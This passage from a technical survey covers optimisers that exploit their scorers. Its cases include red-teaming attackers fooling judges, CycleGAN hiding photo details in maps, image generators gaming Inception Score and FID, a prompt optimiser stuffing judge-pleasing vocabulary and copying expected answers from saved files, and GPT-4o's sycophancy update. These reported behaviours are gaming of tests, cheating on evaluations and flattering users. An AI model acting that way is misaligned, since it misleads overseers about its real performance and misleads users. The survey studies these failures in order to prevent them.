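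In the other kind, the target did something undesirable but unrelated to the attacker's goal, and Opus credited the attacker anyway. Liu and colleagues selected 274 credited successes where Opus's written explanation suggested this mistake. One of the researchers reviewed every case by hand and found that none had achieved the attacker's goal. Jev correctly rejected 223 of the 274.

Liu and colleagues chose these cases because they looked suspicious, so the cases don't show how common the error is. As the researchers point out, the cases also don't show that the attacker *learned* to cause it. Jev may not be a better scorer overall, since it recognised only 66.5% of the successes that Opus had credited in a larger set, and nobody checked how many of Opus's credited successes were real. Another model, trained on Opus's verdicts, agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time, but a model trained this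 way can also learn Opus's mistakes.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a clearer case of an attacker learning to exploit its score. Against one defence, the attacker could choose both the phrase the target was supposed to produce and the text around it. It soon learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target more likely to echo it, which raised the score without showing a realistic weakness in the defence. The paper recommends using scores that closely match real-world success and reading the attacks instead of relying on one number.

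Other projects try to prevent or detect false successes in different ways:

- *RedRFT* (2025), a standard test setup for these methods, subtracts a cost for gibberish from the attacker's reward.
- *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses GPT-4o as a separate judge after training, and found substantial agreement between automatic scores and human ratings.
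- *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) attacks models that use software tools, and its judge examines their actions and the resulting state of the system.

The last approach is probably the hardest to fool, because a reply that merely describes a harmful action leaves no trace in the system, but it doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself. A separate judge can catch exploits specific to the training scorer but will miss errors that both share. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tried using the target as its own scorer, with criteria written by a larger model. This is convenient when no stronger judge is available, but a target that can't recognise a kind of harm may both produce it and fail to score it as harmful.

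### Which part stands still

In most red-teaming runs, the target and the scorer are both frozen. The developers want the attacker to exploit the target, but its reward rises just as much when it exploits the scorer. What the attacker learns depends on which is easier, as with a GAN's generator.

FGSM training makes new examples from the current classifier at every step, but it always makes them the same way, by taking one step of a set size using the gradient at a single point. The classifier learns to defeat that method. New examples are therefore not enough to make it robust if the method that produces them is fixed and too weak.

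A fixed component doesn't always get exploited. PGD is a fixed rule, and it has held up well because fooling it seems to be about as hard as becoming robust. Tramèr and colleagues improved their training by taking perturbations from frozen models, which the classifier in training could not influence. A fixed component becomes the weak point when the model in training can affect its behavior or inputs and fooling it is easier than doing the task.

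Liu and colleagues leave joint training of the attacker and the target for future work. In that setup, only the scorer would stay fixed. The target would be rewarded for harmful replies that the scorer mislabels as compliant, and the attacker would get no reward for provoking them, so training would not encourage either model to expose the scorer's error.

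## Cases from image generation and deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments designed to study exploits. Developers have also found exploits while building or running systems for other purposes. Their case reports show that exploits occur outside such experiments and what forms they take there. The reports can't show how common exploits are, because developers rarely publish uneventful runs and can't report exploits they missed. The reports are also weak evidence about causes, since developers often change several things at once and seldom repeat a run with only one change.

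### CycleGAN's hidden signal

CycleGAN converts one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, without matched pairs to learn from. One generator, F, turns photographs into maps, and a second, G, turns maps into photographs. Each has its own discriminator. A discriminator would accept any realistic map, even one of the wrong town, so the two generators also minimise a reconstruction loss:

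$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. The loss is low if converting an image to the other type and back returns the original. The designers hoped this would make each map show the same place as its photograph.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the generated maps. One original photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map was plain grey there, yet the photograph G made from this map had the dots in the right places. When they amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

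The researchers then added noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in the fine pattern, not in the visible map.

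The designers' objective made this exploit hard to avoid. A map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map. The original photograph can't be reconstructed perfectly from an ordinary map, and F could lower the loss further only by encoding the missing details in the map.

G acts as a judge here, because F gets a low loss only if G can recover the photograph. G kept learning throughout, but this made the exploit easier. Chu and colleagues altered maps to make G produce a photograph of their choice, and the alteration they needed got smaller as training went on. F and G are trained to lower the same loss, unlike a generator and discriminator, which are trained against each other, so G learned to decode the pattern that F learned to encode. Updating a judge therefore helps only if its training penalises it for accepting the exploit.

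In principle, the map discriminator's training penalised the pattern, since real maps lack it, but the pattern may have been too faint for the discriminator to detect. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to hold the missing information openly. They left testing this for later work.

### Numbers written as text

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model that makes images from text prompts by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The judge had two parts. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, wrote a short description of each image, and a program called BERTScore measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained.

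When a prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the policy learned to write something resembling that number on the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Researchers already knew that text in a picture can mislead a model about what the picture shows. The turtle example fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because writing in ordinary pictures usually agrees with what they show, but adding writing doesn't change how many turtles there are.

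The problem was visible in the images. Black and colleagues left the judge unchanged, picked by hand the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate, and used that version's images as examples. They noted Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping training early. Picking a version by hand works when the exploit is as obvious as a misspelling of "turtles", but it would be much less reliable for a subtle one.

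They also trained a policy on four prompts using ImageReward, a reward model for images, and scored the results with a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 queries to ImageReward. They considered this over-optimisation real but not severe.

Another policy, trained directly on the aesthetic predictor, which had learned from 176,000 human ratings, turned realistic pictures into artistic drawings. This was less clearly an exploit. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, so the judge may have predicted people's preferences correctly and failed only if the user wanted a photograph.

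### Raising the Inception Score without better images

Researchers usually compare image generators by automatic measures, and these can also fail under optimisation. Two of the best known use Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The Inception Score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

where p(y|x) is the classifier's list of category probabilities for a generated image x, and p(y) is the average of those lists over all generated images. The score is high if the classifier is confident about each image but the images fall into many categories. If it is certain about every image and they divide evenly among k categories, the score is k. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the score ranges from 1 to 1,000.

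The formula doesn't use real images. It also ignores variety within a category, so a generator that produced just one image per category, each labelled with certainty, would get a perfect score of 1,000.

Barratt and Sharma (2018) came close to this maximum in *A Note on the Inception Score*. They took images from a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10, assigned them to the 1,000 categories in turn, and adjusted each image's pixels to raise the classifier's probability for its category. The altered images looked no more natural than before but scored about 900, when the highest published scores were around 10. When they started from random pixels instead, the score was 986 and the images were about as meaningless as the fooling images of 2015.

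That was a deliberate attack, but the score has also failed without one. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) describes generators trained on celebrity faces with an added component that altered their input noise. When one of them was tested without this component, most of its faces were severely broken, but they still scored 2.58, compared with about 3.2 for real faces and 1.84 for an ordinary generator. ImageNet has no category for faces, so the classifier could only sort the images by which objects they resembled.

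Barratt and Sharma warned that researchers also optimise the score indirectly when they use it to choose a model's settings or decide when to stop training. This tends to favour models whose images are closer to adversarial examples. The research community adds to this effect by promoting models with high scores, though Barratt and Sharma expected this to matter only over a long time. They recommended using the score only for generators trained on ImageNet, and also checking that the generator has not memorised its training images.

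### Lowering the Fréchet distance by choosing images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does use real images. It takes 2,048 numbers, called features, from a late layer of the Inception network for each image. It then compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features between real images (r) and generated ones (g):

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

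With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on real images, and 4 and 1 on generated ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. If the generated values were instead 3 half the time and 7 the other half, the distance would be zero, whatever the shape of the real distribution. FID can miss a difference if the features don't capture it or if it leaves their mean and covariance unchanged.

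The first of these weaknesses turned out to be large. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, searched for sampling weights that minimised FID, and drew 50,000 images using those weights. They did not change the generator or any image. To test whether the selected images were better, they also calculated the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

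| Subject of images | FID, random selection | FID, optimised selection | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could see no clear difference in the images, though a real improvement of 60% would be obvious. Images with the highest and lowest weights had visible flaws about equally often.

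"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" found that, in pictures of faces, FID was most sensitive to regions outside the face, where the classifier detected ImageNet categories such as seat belts and bow ties. Selecting generated images so that the right number appear to contain seat belts therefore lowers FID, even if the faces are no better.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces but produced more distorted faces. Human raters in an earlier study preferred StyleGAN2, which also scored better on the CLIP-based distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the generator learned from the discriminator to reproduce features that matter for ImageNet categories. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) describes a similar case, in which the worse of two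 face generators got the better FID because the mix of categories predicted for its images was closer to the mix predicted for real images.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run and for comparing small changes in settings. When the generators differ a lot, they advise checking FID against features from a network not trained on ImageNet. By that standard, Munk and colleagues' comparison of StyleGAN2 with and without their penalty is fairly reliable evidence.

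### When the distance becomes the training loss

For years, researchers mostly used FID to compare generators after training. It was difficult to use as a training loss because a reliable estimate needs around 50,000 images, far more than a training step can process. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) got around this by storing features from recent images. Their method, FD-loss, calculates the distance over all the stored features but computes gradients only for the current batch of about 1,000 images.

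One of their generators reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, because FID compares images with the statistics of the training set, and any other set of photographs differs slightly from those. The generated images therefore scored better than real ones, although people could still easily tell them apart. In response, Yang and colleagues proposed dividing the distance in each of six feature networks by the distance for real validation images, then averaging the results. Real images then score 1, and the best generator scored 1.89.

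In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) continued such training for longer, using the Inception distance alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, this distance fell by 29.4% while the CLIP-based distance rose by 8.5%, a pattern they call *Fréchet hacking*. Separately, they froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The best pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but left clearly visible marks.

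Their remedy adds a feature network that keeps learning. Its updates raise the distance between real and generated images, and the generator's updates lower it, as in a GAN. At first, the new network exploited its own training objective by producing ever larger features, and FID rose to 10.69. Doubling all the features quadruples the distance, so the network could raise it without finding any new differences between the images. Gao, Zhou and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the features so that they always have a standard spread on real images.

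The table compares training with three frozen networks to training with those three plus the updated network. The last column gives the average relative distance over three networks, including CLIP, that neither method used in training.

| Generator | Training | FID | Distance on networks not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | Frozen networks | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B | Updated network added | 0.79 | 6.03 |
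| JiT-L | Frozen networks | 0.77 | 5.46 |
| JiT-L | Updated network added | 0.73 | 3.20 |
| pMF-L | Frozen networks | 0.78 | 2.72 |
| pMF-L | Updated network added | 0.77 | 2.57 |
| Real validation images | – | 1.68 | 1.00 |

The gains are large for the JiT generators and small for pMF-L. Adding the same extra network but keeping it frozen made the results worse on all three measures. This is a cleaner comparison of frozen and updated judges than most from language models, because both cases use the same network. But every score in the table is a Fréchet distance, so a generator could score better and still have flaws that don't change a mean or covariance.

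Training on frozen networks was also useful before it went wrong. The original JiT-B, which needs many steps per image, scored 15.06 on the networks not used in training. FD-loss turned it into a one-step generator and lowered the score to 8.45. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) applies FD-loss to the decoder, the part of some generators that turns an internal code into an image.

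### A prompt optimiser that learned the judge's vocabulary

Language model developers report similar problems. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that the documents published with recent leading models describe reward hacking, and that some hacks have caused real-world incidents. Their definition of reward hacking is broad enough to include rewards that don't come from a learned judge. They also warn that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to use hacks the monitor misses.

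*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a production system that reviewed contracts and other documents. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the system's instructions to raise its test scores. This *prompt optimiser* changes only the instructions, so neither model's parameters change.

In one test, the judge was a language model that compared the system's explanation of a faulty clause with a human reviewer's. The optimiser made the system begin every explanation with standard wording full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying faulty clauses didn't change, which showed that the gain came from the wording.

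Wahi's revised design lets the optimiser propose changes but not apply them. Fixed rules limit the size of each change, and no model can overrule their rejections. Another model then reviews the text, partly for phrases copied from test cases. The system also keeps some cases hidden from the optimiser. These steps make it harder to memorise the test, but hidden cases wouldn't reveal the vocabulary exploit if the same judge scored them, because the standard wording would raise those scores too.

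In another case, the proxy was a judge's average error when it rated software on a five-point scale. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped producing readable scores. The test program filled in a 3 for every missing score. Most reference scores were close enough to 3 that the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the broken prompt as the best. A person found the mistake while checking the results.

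Systems with access to files cheated more directly, by copying the expected answers from saved results of earlier tests. One got all 47 contract cases right this way, but only 68.1% without file access. Wahi discovered this because one faulty case required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No real review would do that, so passing the case was a sign of cheating. Wahi now adds impossible cases on purpose and investigates any perfect score.

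Tuning a judge can also make its measured accuracy misleading. Wahi tuned the software judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it gave exactly the reference score for 80% of them. On all 54 directories, the same prompt matched only 51.9%, which implies about 41% agreement on the other 39. Senior engineers had scored only the first 15, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the rest. The drop probably reflects some overfitting by the judge, but errors in the model's labels could also have contributed.

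Four attempts to improve the rubric's content didn't help, but requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories. Wahi reports one run per setting, though repeated runs usually differed by at most one case.

Wahi's checks rejected or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds of optimisation. This count doesn't measure how often exploits occur, because six of the changes simply lowered the test score and the count omits any exploit that passed the checks. All the models came from one company's model family, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the systems are internal.

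### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had not rated the new answers GPT-4o wrote during training, so a learned model presumably predicted the ratings.

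User ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.4 points, and two changes each shift the total by 0.25 points towards flattery. The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and training then makes flattery more common.

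OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test, so the trial was a poor independent check on whether approval still meant that the answers were good.

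Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their judgment was the closest thing OpenAI had to a hidden measure, but the company released the update anyway because the results from users were positive. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday early use and feedback had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

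OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, offer users an optional early trial, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the measured results were good.

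OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't isolate the effect of the new rating signal. The company could have done so by training the same model with and without the signal and comparing how sycophantic the two versions were. Restoring the old version undid all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the improvement afterwards which change mattered most.
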